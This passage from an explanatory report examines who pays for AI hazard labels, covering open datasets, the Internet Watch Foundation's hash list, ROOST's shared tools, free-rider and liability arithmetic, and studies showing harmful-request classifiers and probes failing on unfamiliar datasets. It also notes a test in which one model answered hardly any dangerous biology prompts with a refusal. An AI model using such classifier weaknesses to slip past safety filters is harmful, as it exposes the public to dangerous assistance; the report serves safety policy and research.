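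A team at Peking University soon built on this work by taking questions from the transcripts, having a language model answer them, and hiring annotators to judge whether the answers were harmful in any of 14 ways. The resulting dataset, BeaverTails (2023), has labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs. Researchers can use it for free, but its licence forbids commercial use, such as training a company's product on it.

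Waymo's driving scenes, Redwood's injury examples and OpenAI's small moderation set are also open releases. In most of these cases a developer paid, which is some evidence against the free-riding theory that developers leave safety data to others. A company may publish its data because it can copy the uses outside researchers find for it, or because it wants to recruit those researchers. But the theory predicts too little sharing rather than none at all, and OpenAI and Waymo both withheld some of their labels.

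Nobody is obliged to keep an open release up to date either. Anthropic's transcripts record what people tried on models from 2022, so a developer who wants to know about this year's tricks needs another source.

### A members' pool

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has run a pool of hazard labels for years. Its staff find and grade images of child sexual abuse, and companies pay to use the results. In 2024, IWF staff assessed 424,047 reports, mostly of web pages, and confirmed 291,273, according to the charity's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts*. The public and other outside sources supplied some of these reports, but the charity's own analysts found 63% of them by searching.

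A person looks at each image, grades its severity and adds details about what it shows. A separate team checks the grading. Software then turns the file into a hash, a string of characters that works as a fingerprint. When someone uploads a picture to a member's website, the member's computers calculate its hash and compare it with the charity's list. Some kinds of hash match only an identical file, while others also match cropped or resized copies. By the end of 2025 the list held 3,224,085 hashes, including 317,101 that staff added that year, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*.

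A hash lets companies share a judgement about an image without sharing the image. When Sama collected abuse images for OpenAI, the files themselves were the problem, and the project collapsed. IWF members can use its hash list without holding such files. The list also reduces harm to annotators, because one team can grade an image that moderators at dozens of companies would otherwise have to see.

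The IWF's hash list can't recognise an image that nobody has graded, so companies also need classifiers, which need real examples to learn from. According to the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, the charity partly meets this need by letting firms that make detection software work on its images in a secure environment and take away their own kind of hash, but not the images. A pool of labels about pathogens might let developers test or train classifiers in the same way.

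OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere joined in 2025, according to the IWF's *How We Work With Companies*. An AI developer can use the list to block uploads of known abuse images and to remove such images from its training data.

Members pay from about £1,000 to £90,000 or more a year, depending on their size and industry, according to the IWF's *Fees*. In the year to March 2025 the charity had 210 members and the following income.

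| Source of income | Amount | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Members' subscriptions | £4.86 million | 69% |
| Nominet, which runs the .uk domain | £0.80 million | 11% |
| UK Home Office | £0.53 million | 7% |
| Other grants and partnerships | £0.45 million | 6% |
| Donations, interest and trading | £0.41 million | 6% |
| **Total** | **£7.05 million** | **100%** |

The money also pays for public campaigns and for getting web pages taken down, so it doesn't show what labelling alone costs. Only 54 members subscribed to the hash lists in 2025. Others use services such as lists of web pages to block or of offenders' code words. Still, the accounts show that companies, some of them direct competitors, will pay for shared human judgements year after year. Income has grown by more than half since 2021, and government grants have never made up more than 9% of it, according to the Charity Commission's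 *Financial history INTERNET WATCH FOUNDATION*.

### Sharing the tool and keeping the labels

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), an American non-profit, gives away software instead of labels. According to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025), it began in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years. That is a little under $7 million a year.

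ROOST's founding partners included Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox, along with the AI Collaborative, the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Project Liberty Institute and several organisations linked to Eric Schmidt. François stresses in *Launching ROOST* that it is not a membership body for companies. Its software is free to everyone, so companies that give nothing can use it on the same terms as the founding partners.

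The idea comes from computer security. In the 1980s most companies wrote their own security software, and in the 1990s they began to share free tools. Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, says in Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* that people on online safety teams still tend to build everything from scratch and start again when they change employers.

ROOST's main product is Coop, which shows suspicious material to a human reviewer, records the decision and reports child abuse to the American authorities' clearing house. ROOST released the first full version in June 2026. Its *Coop 1.0* mentions an organisation with tens of millions of users that expects to cut its spending on safety software by about 95%. The messaging company Kyodo runs Coop for $260 a month, 60% less than the alternatives, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026). ROOST chose these examples,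 so they may flatter the product.

Coop gives Kyodo a cheap place to make its judgements, but it contains no hazard labels, so Kyodo's own people still have to do the judging. The trained models that companies release through ROOST come closer to shared labels, because each one retains some of its annotators' knowledge. Roblox released three in August 2026. One screens voice chat in 30 languages and catches 61% of violations at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless speech, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. Mistral, a French developer, has contributed a classifier for text and images, and the research institute Mila has built one that detects signs of suicide risk.

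The most telling case is a classifier for new images of child abuse that OpenAI released in November 2026. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes how the company previously relied on a classifier and a library of hashes from Thorn, a non-profit. Thorn's *2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that 86 companies used its detection products in the first half of 2026. OpenAI now gives its own classifier free to organisations that can review and report what it flags, and nobody outside OpenAI needs to see the images it was trained on.

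The drawback is that users inherit mistakes they can't correct. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI admits that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that it has not been tested on video. The researchers who trained an agent to play Road Runner fixed a similar weakness by spending 20 minutes on their old labels. A small company that finds a fault in OpenAI's classifier can only adjust the cut-off or report the problem.

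Outsiders also have difficulty finding the faults. Few organisations may lawfully hold the images needed to test such a tool, and no company had published an account of how well its own tool worked until OpenAI did. OpenAI wants independent tests that compare all the available tools, and ROOST announced a study of their accuracy six days before the release. Such tests will require somebody to hold a trusted set of labels, so sharing tools doesn't entirely remove the need to share labels.

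### Setting fees without handing over control

Splitting the IWF's subscriptions equally would cost each member about £23,000 a year. A start-up would leave at that price, while a large company would hardly notice it. Fees that rise with company size keep both as members, and a large company can't refuse to pay and keep using the list, because only members can use it. ROOST can't make its users pay in this way, so it will need new donations when its first $27 million runs out.

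The IWF works out its fees with its members but limits their power over its board. Members nominate representatives to a funding council, which elects three of the 11 trustees. Companies provide most of the money but hold just over a quarter of the seats. The chair and six other trustees are independent. This arrangement is closer to the Gujarat audits, where plants had no control over the auditors, than to a developer hiring its own testers.

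No single member can do much damage by leaving. A member that pays £90,000 provides less than 2% of subscription income, and the charity aims to keep enough in reserve to run its hotline and essential support for a year. A pool for labels about pathogens would be far more fragile, because only a few companies build the most capable models. If five of them shared the cost equally and one left, the others' bills would rise by a quarter, which might persuade another to leave.

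A legal duty would give companies a reason to keep supporting such a pool. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator now tells certain online services, through its codes, to use hash matching, which gives them a reason to subscribe to a hash list. The EU's code of practice could similarly encourage developers to join a pool if its labels counted as part of the evidence that they had tested their models properly.

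### Keeping labels current

Some labels last much longer than others. An abuse image remains an abuse image, so its hash never goes out of date. Web pages come and go. The IWF added an average of 1,212 addresses a day to its blocking list in 2025, yet the list held only 6,923 on a typical day. A simple rule for queues gives the average stay:

average stay = average number on the list / number added each day

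Dividing 6,923 by 1,212 gives about six days. The true figure may be closer to ten, because the list had only 260,699 different addresses over the year, or an average of 714 a day. Either way, the pages need constant checking. Staff check them daily and update the list twice a day.

A grant or a single release can be enough for labels that stay useful, such as those about nuclear physics. Labels about jailbreaks go out of date, so they need steady funding, which is easier to get from subscribers than from a foundation that wants to fund something new each year. The IWF has shown that a pool can keep its labels current, at least when its own staff can search for new examples. The newest jailbreaks are in developers' private traffic, so whoever runs the pool would have to persuade members to share them.

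### Letting small firms in

The IWF's *How to join* requires applicants to have traded for more than 12 months, to employ more than two unrelated people full time and to show that they can keep data secure. Those rules exclude many start-ups, but they serve more than the charity's convenience, since an offender with access to the list could check which images it would miss.

The charity now offers smaller companies Image Intercept, which checks uploads against the list without full membership. The Home Office helped pay for it, according to the IWF's *Teens face crisis of online sexual exploitation*. The free version allows up to a million checks a month. During 2025 it compared 12,607,541 images and videos with the list and found 16,339 matches, or about one in 770, according to the IWF's *Image Intercept*. These companies used the labels for free, while larger members and taxpayers covered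 the cost.

Volunteers who run small social networks may still miss out. IFTAS, a group that supports such networks, was unsure in *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025) whether they would be eligible for the IWF's service, what they might have to pay and whether it would suit their software and privacy rules. OpenAI's classifier is free, but it requires somebody to review disturbing images and report them, which a volunteer may be unable or unwilling to do.

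### Staying within competition law

Rivals who meet to share costs can also agree on things that competition law forbids. If the leading AI developers set up a labelling pool, they could fix the hourly rate for virologists, who may have few other buyers for that work. The developers could also refuse to admit a new competitor, or learn from one another's labelling requests which hazards a model handles badly and when it is due to launch.

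An independent organisation can avoid most of this by hiring the annotators and setting their pay itself, publishing its admission rules, and keeping each member's requests secret from the others. The IWF already employs its own analysts and publishes its entry requirements. Under American law, joint research ventures that register with the authorities are liable only for the actual damage they cause, not the usual triple damages, and a labelling pool might well qualify for this protection.

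The Internet Watch Foundation's long history suggests that competitors can lawfully pay for labels together. It is weaker evidence that they can also share their products' weaknesses, because competitors could learn a great deal about a developer's product from a record of the questions that got past its safeguards, whereas graded abuse images reveal nothing about members' products.

### Agreeing on what is dangerous

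Companies can share labels only if they would have made roughly the same ones. The Internet Watch Foundation has an unusual advantage because the law defines most of what it looks for. It records enough detail about each image to classify it under the laws of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and under an Interpol standard for material illegal in 196 countries.

AI developers have no common standard for judging a chatbot's answer about viruses or suicide, and even experts often disagree about what is acceptable. A pool could avoid some of this disagreement by recording facts instead of verdicts, such as whether an answer names a particular technique or leaves out a crisis line. Each developer could then apply its own rules. Annotators would take longer over each case, but the labels would suit more members. A separate problem is that labels made for one model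 may not work well on another.

### Giving up an advantage

No company wins customers by having a better list of abuse images. Hazard labels for chatbots are different, because they affect how often a model refuses harmless questions, and users notice that. A developer with unusually good labels may therefore prefer to keep them. It gains from joining a pool only if

S > F + A

where S is what it saves on labelling, F is the fee and A is the value of the lead it gives up. Suppose it saves $2 million and pays $400,000. It should join if its lead is worth less than $1.6 million. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is 0.016% of a year's sales, so even a slight advantage could keep it out.

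None of the three designs has really overcome developers' reluctance to share labels that give them an advantage. Anthropic released only a small part of what it knew, the IWF's members share labels that give nobody a competitive advantage, and OpenAI gave away a classifier for a problem that every company wants solved. Developers are most likely to share labels for hazards like that, where one company's failure embarrasses the whole industry. For other hazards, a pool could let members contribute their labels a year late, once most of the advantage has gone. It could also pay for new labels, so that members don't have to give up ones they already own.

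## Whether developers left alone buy too few hazard labels

It makes sense for a pool, a foundation or a government to pay for hazard labels only if developers would otherwise buy too few. If developers already buy about the right number, outside money mostly saves them an expense.

### Two rules for when to stop buying

A developer deciding whether to buy another thousand labels compares the price with its own likely gain, such as fewer lawsuits and fewer lost customers. Each batch is usually worth less than the one before, because early batches correct the model's most frequent mistakes and later ones deal with more unusual cases. The developer stops buying when the next batch is worth no more than it costs.

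The economist Paul Samuelson gave the rule for society as a whole in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). He was writing about what are now called public goods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains. Many people benefit from the same unit, so it is worth buying as long as their gains, added together, exceed the price:

the developer stops when b₁ = p

society should stop when b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = p

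Here p is the price of one more batch of labels and b₁ is what that batch is worth to the developer. The other b's are what it is worth to everyone else, including users, bystanders and any rival that could train on it.

A developer can buy far fewer labels than would be best for society. Suppose, with invented figures, that every thousand labels cost $50,000. The first thousand are worth $200,000 to the developer, the second thousand half as much as the first, the third thousand a third as much as the first, and so on. The developer buys 4,000 labels, because the fourth thousand are worth exactly $50,000. If every thousand are worth ten times as much to society as to the developer, the best number for society is 40,000.

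The gap is smaller if extra labels lose value faster. If the second batch is worth a quarter of the first and the third a ninth, the developer buys 2,000 labels and the best number is about 6,000. So when nine tenths of the benefit goes to others, the developer may buy a tenth or a third of the best number, depending on how quickly extra labels lose value.

### Five developers and one set of labels

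Hazard labels have a further complication, which is that several developers may need the same ones. The following example uses invented figures throughout.

Five developers each sell a chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous answers about the same rare hazard. The expected harm is $1 million per chatbot, or $5 million in total. One set of labels costs $0.8 million and would let any developer that has it prevent the harm from its own chatbot. If all five used the set, society would gain a net $4.2 million.

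Each developer bears only $400,000 of the $1 million of harm its chatbot causes, mostly in lost customers and legal costs. The other $600,000 falls on people who can't make the developer pay. No developer will spend $800,000 on labels to save $400,000, so all the harm occurs.

Suppose the law makes each developer bear the full $1 million of harm. Each one saves $1 million by spending $800,000, so all five buy labels and the harm stops. But if they keep their labels private, they spend $4 million on five near-identical sets, and virologists answer the same questions five times. Society then gains $1 million, instead of the $4.2 million it would gain if the developers shared one set.

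The obvious remedy, requiring developers to share whatever labels they buy, creates a new problem because each developer would then prefer somebody else to pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report by Blomquist, Siegel and other researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, warns that companies may invest less if they expect to have to share their safety advances while bearing the costs alone.

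This differs a little from the textbook free-rider problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, two people each value a radio station at 100, but it costs 150 to build. Whoever builds it alone loses 50, so neither builds it, whatever the other does. Developers that face full liability and must share their labels would each rather buy the labels than have nobody buy them, so they only need to settle who pays.

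How badly could that go? Suppose the five decide at the same moment, without talking, and each buys with probability x. A developer that buys is sure to end up $0.2 million better off. One that waits saves the full $1 million, but only if at least one of the other four buys. The developers have no reason to change their behaviour when the two choices are equally good:

0.2 = 1 − (1 − x)⁴

That gives x ≈ 5.4%, and the chance that nobody buys is (1 − x)⁵, or about 76%. With two developers instead of five it would be 64%, so adding developers makes it less likely that any of them will buy. Real developers can talk to one another and would probably do better, but the harm continues while they negotiate who pays.

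If one developer's chatbot accounted for 60% of the harm, that developer would itself lose $1.2 million under existing law, so it would buy the set alone. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". An industry with one dominant company may therefore have a smaller shortage of labels than one with companies of equal size.

### What each remedy repairs

The table compares the remedies in the same invented example. "Private" means that each developer keeps its labels to itself.

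| Arrangement | Sets bought | Spent on labels | Harm prevented | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers left alone | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Full liability, private labels | 5 | $4 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| 55% subsidy, private labels | 5 | $4 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| Government buys one set for all five | 1 | $0.8 million | $5 million | $4.2 million |
| Members' pool splits the cost of one set | 1 | $0.8 million | $5 million | $4.2 million |

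Liability makes developers take harm to strangers into account, but here it would change their decision only if victims recovered more than two thirds of the $600,000 that now falls on them. If victims recovered half, each developer would bear $700,000 and still refuse to pay $800,000. Someone injured by a driverless car may well recover that much, but someone who catches an engineered virus will struggle to prove that a chatbot helped to make it.

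Liability also gives developers too little reason to prevent very large disasters, because shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth. Suppose some labels would cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in ten million, which makes them worth $1 million a year to society. If a developer worth $2 trillion, the top of the range that media reports have suggested for Anthropic, bought those labels, it would save its shareholders at most $200,000 a year. Insurance doesn't make up the difference. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic has told investors that the damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure.

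A subsidy works without anyone having to prove fault. If the government pays 55% of the price, each developer pays $360,000 to save $400,000, and all five buy. But taxpayers then spend $2.2 million toward five copies of the same labels. Buying one set and giving it to everyone would cost taxpayers $800,000, provided officials know which labels developers need.

Subsidised or free labels also leave developers' other incentives unchanged. A developer still has to decide how cautious to make its classifier, and a more cautious classifier annoys customers by refusing more harmless questions. If $600,000 of the harm still falls on strangers, the developer may set the cut-off for refusing questions too loosely, however good the labels are. Liability would push the developer towards a better cut-off.

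Some public money will replace money that developers would have spent anyway. Studies of American public radio, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, found that each extra dollar from the government reduced private contributions by only 12 to 19 cents. Companies would probably cut back more than radio listeners do, because listeners may enjoy giving, which is unlikely to motivate a company.

Pooling avoids the duplication. Each of the five pays $160,000 and saves $400,000, so they should all join without any new law, as long as non-members can't use the labels. If the pool publishes its labels, a developer can leave and still use them, so the data trust that Chan and colleagues propose would need royalties to pay for the safety data it gave away.

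But a pool run for its members counts only its members' losses. Suppose a second set of labels, for a rarer hazard, would cost $2.5 million and prevent another $5 million of harm, of which only $2 million would fall on the members. They would vote against buying it. With full liability, they would save the whole $5 million and vote in favour. The two remedies therefore work much better together, because liability makes developers count other people's losses and the pool spares them from paying for the same labels five times.

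A pool that charges members according to how much they benefit also gives each developer a reason to claim that its chatbot hardly ever meets the hazard. The Groves–Clarke mechanism, from economics, removes that incentive. Each developer states what the set is worth to it after paying its share. An honest developer here would state $240,000. The pool buys the set if the stated values add up to zero or more, and pays each developer the sum of what the others stated. A developer's own statement can't raise its payment, so it gains nothing by lying.

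The drawback is that each developer would receive $960,000, for a total of $4.8 million, to agree on buying $800,000 of labels. Variants without these payments waste money in other ways. Charging by company size, as the Internet Watch Foundation does, is cruder but much cheaper.

### The case that the market already works

People who think developers buy enough labels can accept all this arithmetic and dispute one number, the $400,000. A developer buys a set when

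s × H > c

where H is the harm from its own system that the labels would prevent, s is the share of that harm that comes back to the developer, and c is the price. In the example, s has to exceed 80%. If the set cost $50,000, 5% would be enough. Cheap labels for serious hazards can therefore be worth buying even for a developer that bears very little of the harm.

Most labels are cheap by the largest companies' standards. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. At that rate, it spent $800,000 about every 23 minutes.

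There are also reasons to think s is higher than it looks. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. The company had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and a bank or hospital paying that much can switch to another developer. Analysts at Fudan University think Anthropic's public stance on safety strengthens its market position. If they are right, the company earns something back from being careful. The company also says in its filing that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, so it sometimes accepts a commercial cost. Fear of stricter regulation also raises s.

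Developers can cover the cost of safety labels through the price of a chatbot subscription. Ronald Coase pointed out that British lighthouses were often financed in a similar way, by charging ships in port. John Stuart Mill had argued in the nineteenth century that nobody would build a lighthouse for personal gain, because passing ships couldn't be made to pay.

This arrangement is weak because a competitor can leave out the expensive part. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a shopping centre with free parking. If a rival opens next door without a car park, its customers can use the first centre's spaces, and it can undercut the first centre's prices. A developer that relies on other people's published labels, or uses none, has the same advantage.

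Customers can also reward only what they notice. A business soon finds out if a model invents figures or insults its clients, but it will probably never learn how the model answers questions about pathogens, and it won't lose money if those answers are bad. The market should therefore be much better at getting developers to buy labels for hazards that hurt or embarrass paying customers than for other hazards.

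Another objection is that labels kept private are not a public good. This is true, and it means no developer can free-ride by waiting for a rival to buy them. But the resulting safety still benefits strangers, so secrecy removes only one of the two reasons for buying too few. It also leads to more duplication, so developers may buy too many labels for the hazards they all worry about and too few for the rest.

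Experiments suggest that people free-ride less than the simplest theory predicts. In a typical experiment, ten students each receive €10 and secretly decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. A selfish student contributes nothing, since each euro they put in gives them back only 20 cents. But contributions usually reach 40% to 60% of the total that would be best for the group. They fall when the same people play repeatedly, and rise when people can talk face to face.

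Leading developers talk to one another, but they also compete year after year and answer to investors, so it is hard to say which result applies. According to the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic won't slow its development of stronger models on its own and wants the whole industry to do so together. This is discouraging because a company behaves this way when it expects rivals to profit from its restraint, although slowing down costs far more than buying labels.

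### When one careless developer is enough

In the example so far, each developer's labels prevent a separate $1 million of harm. That is a fair description of driverless cars, or of chatbots talking to people in crisis, because a person in distress is unlikely to try five chatbots looking for the most harmful reply. But someone who wants to make a pathogen might try all five, and if four refuse and the fifth helps, the first four developers' labels have prevented very little harm.

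Economists call a problem "weakest-link" when everyone's protection depends on the least careful participant. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety, comparing it with disease control, where an outbreak in one country can spread to others. They contrast it with "best-shot" problems, which one excellent solution can solve for everybody. Hazard labels for weapons involve both, because a single good set could serve every developer, but protection is limited by the least careful developer that has a capable model.

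That weakens the case for relying on each developer's self-interest. In SecureBio's tests, one model refused nearly all the dangerous biology prompts and another refused hardly any. Reputation and customer pressure had evidently not brought both developers to the same standard. Liability might do so, at least for developers the courts can reach, since none would want to have the only chatbot that helps with such requests. It would do little about an open-weight model from a company with no assets in the victim's country. Giving that company good labels free might help more, if it chose to use them.

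Blomquist and colleagues warn that describing safety as everybody's concern may make the leading developers feel less responsible for it. Their report is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how much safety work companies do or should do. The available evidence on that is indirect.

### What companies research

Research papers give the broadest view of companies' priorities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, the researchers classed 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability. They split credit for joint papers by author, so a company that employed two of four authors got half a paper.

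Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities. These results are some evidence against the view that companies simply leave safety to others.

The topics that companies chose to research fit the theory better. Company research concentrated on alignment, which means training models to behave as intended, and on testing before release. Both can make a product better as well as safer. Only 4% of company papers covered a group of high-risk topics that included medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. In the whole collection, Strauss and colleagues found just four papers on moderation and filtering, the kind of work that produced OpenAI's 2022 classifier. Blomquist and colleagues list tools for detecting harmful content among the safety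 measures that can be separated from making models more capable. Developers get fewer side benefits from such work, so they have less reason to pay for it.

But the universities, which don't sell chatbots, devoted only 6% of their papers to the same high-risk topics, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with catastrophic risks from the models themselves, which they trace to a school of philosophy.

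The 4% figure is also a poor guide to rare hazards. It comes from a search of titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital", "phishing" and "persuasive". The listed terms don't cover pathogens, suicide or road accidents, so a company could publish many papers on biological weapons without raising the figure.

Most importantly, the number of papers doesn't measure spending. One paper may use $200,000 of expert labels, while another may take only an afternoon's reanalysis of old data. A developer that buys a million labels and publishes nothing adds nothing to the count. Such unpublished spending may be increasingly common, since Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company wanted to keep its findings from competitors.

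Strauss and colleagues do offer one example that bears on deterrence. Families sued Character.ai, a company whose chatbots play characters, alleging that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Meta later loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its bots. The lawsuit against a rival evidently did not deter Meta, though one decision by one company proves little.

### What companies disclose

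Figures on spending are scarcer. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

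Computing power is an especially bad measure of labelling. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warning that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. A virologist who spends a week grading answers uses almost no computing power. Anthropic could double its purchases of hazard labels without visibly changing the 6%.

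Its draft prospectus gave no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It said that the returns were unclear and that safety research competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff. This is what the theory predicts. A company that can't tell what it gains from safety work will find it harder to justify funding that work over a new model with obvious revenue. But the prospectus doesn't state which of the two usually gets the resources.

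Even complete accounts would not by themselves show whether developers buy too few labels. A developer that spends 6% of its budget on safety may be spending too little, or it may have reached the point where further labels hardly help. The theory is about the next batch of labels, and total spending is very weak evidence about that.

### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would measure the value of one more batch. A developer could take, say, 20 rare hazards, buy extra labels for ten of them chosen at random, and compare how often its model then fails on each group. The extra batch is worth buying for society if

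(cases met per year) × (fall in failure rate) × (harm per failure) > price

with the benefit counted over one year. Suppose 1,000 expert labels take five minutes each at $167 an hour, the rough price of an hour from Mercor. They cost about $13,900. If the system meets the hazard 200,000 times a year and the labels cut its failure rate by a tenth of a percentage point, they prevent 200 failures. The batch pays for itself if the average failure does more than $70 of harm. If the developer declines to buy it and the true harm is in the thousands, it is buying too few.

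Developers can measure the first two quantities. The harm per failure is much harder to estimate, especially for weapons, where one failure in a million might cause nearly all the harm. For common hazards such as road accidents, insurers and safety regulators have usable figures.

An auditor could examine several companies' label sets in confidence and report how much they overlap and how much each company spends per hazard. Large overlaps would mean that companies are paying for the same labels, which would strengthen the case for a shared pool of labels even if total spending were generous. Hazards that no company had labelled would suggest a shortage.

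Someone would need access to collect all this. Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics limited samples of data from AI systems in use, giving accredited auditors more data under confidentiality agreements, and giving regulators the power to demand the rest. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators with about as much access as its own risk assessors, and to let them monitor figures such as the 6%. It could also let them monitor spending on hazard labels. Comparing companies would also require a common definition of safety spending, which doesn't yet exist.

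The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may provide a cheaper test. If developers buy many more labels once it applies to their software, they were probably buying too few before. The comparison will be imperfect because many developers sell the same model worldwide and other rules are changing at the same time. No increase would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that customers and reputation were already making developers bear most of the harm, or that developers don't expect injured people to win their claims.

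## Whether hazard labels can be reused and shared safely

Pooling makes sense only if labels made for one system help another. If each developer's labels worked only with its own model, five overlapping sets would not be wasteful. Sharing must also not do more harm than good, which is a worry when the labels concern pathogens or weapons.

### What carries over

A judgement about a request can usually be reused across systems. If a virologist decides that a question seeks help making a virus more infectious, the question is just as dangerous whichever chatbot receives it. Similarly, the Pong Blocker worked on unfamiliar agents because the forbidden part of the screen was the same for all of them.

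A ranking of answers depends heavily on the model that wrote them. Anthropic's 2022 preference data records which of two replies from models of that time an annotator thought worse. A newer model may never write anything like either reply. Its developer can still learn from the data that threats are worse than polite refusals, but probably knew that already. The rankings help least with mistakes that only the newer model makes.

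Labels that mark a single answer as harmful, like those in the BeaverTails dataset, can be reused only in some cases. Such a label stays true of the answer, but it is useful for other models only if they give similar answers.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar data

Even labels on requests can carry over poorly from one collection to another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a request. They trained each probe on one set of harmful questions mixed with harmless instructions. On new examples from the same sources, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate across seven language models. But the same probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in a different collection, HarmBench, and no more than about 43% in another, AdvBench.

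To find out why, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each question with something innocent, such as changing "bomb" to "bread" in a question about how to make one. Probes trained on the original questions still flagged most of the innocent versions as harmful. When the researchers reworded the innocent questions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had learned the phrasing typical of harmful questions in their training data, so they failed on a dataset with different phrasing.

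Training on a single source is close to a worst case. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, merged two of them, and held out each of the resulting 17 in turn while training on the rest. The study measured AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in the usual kind of test, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, and 0.912 on the held-out datasets. The classifier therefore put 4 in every 1,000 pairs of prompts in the wrong order on familiar data and 88 on unfamiliar data. With three other language models, AUC fell by between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

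The results varied widely by dataset. The Llama-based classifier caught 98.9% of one held-out set of attacks on AI agents, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. The same method with a small Qwen model caught none of the attacks on agents. A pool therefore can't guarantee its members any particular accuracy.

Collecting dangerous and harmless examples from the same places could make the problem less severe. Eleven of Fomin's datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well just by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts explain the whole drop, because removing the ones he had identified barely changed the results. Seven standard techniques for improving transfer didn't close the gap either.

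A simple adjustment helps a little. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed each request with a short instruction asking the language model to classify that request, before the probe took its reading. This raised AUC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about four points. Asking for a meaningless label, A or B, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign".

More encouragingly, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on WildGuardMix, a collection with detailed harm categories and disguised requests, transferred "relatively well" to three other datasets. Classifiers trained on a broad collection probably transfer better than those trained on a narrow one, which is a reason to pool labels from many contributors.

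The nearest evidence on conversations about self-harm comes from AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested a classifier on 2,123 real companion conversations that were not in its training data. The classifier scored 59 out of 100 on F1, which is high only when a classifier catches most hazards and raises few false alarms. Because 78% of the conversations were unsafe, this score means the classifier caught fewer than half of the unsafe ones, unless its alarms were less accurate than random guesses. It scored 42 on a second dataset, even though that dataset used the same 13 categories of harm as the classifier's training data.

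Labels are also harder to reuse when the format changes. *UniGuard* (2026) tested whether a classifier treats a hazard as the same case when it appears as a user's request, a model's answer or a log of an AI agent's actions. After ordinary safety training, the closest match in another format was the same case only 27% of the time. Training designed to link the formats raised this to about 40%.

A developer that borrows labels therefore has to check them on its own traffic. Suppose it collects 100 of its own hazards and the borrowed classifier catches 43. The true catch rate is then probably between 33% and 53%, which is precise enough to show that the classifier can't be relied on alone. With borrowed labels, the developer needs fewer new examples, but it still has to search its own traffic for hazards to test on.

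### Whose definition of harm

Some of the loss occurs because datasets define harm differently. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares four well-known datasets. In Anthropic's preference data, annotators judge for themselves which reply is more harmful. AdvBench treats anything that breaks a model's safety rules as harmful, BeaverTails focuses on unsafe answers, and HarmBench uses a fixed list of categories.

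The lists of hazard categories differ as well. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) gives 11 categories for one dataset, 14 for BeaverTails and 19 for a third. The shortest list includes political campaigning and tailored financial advice, which some developers would allow. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, several leading developers now refer to a common list from the industry group MLCommons, but many organisations still use their own.

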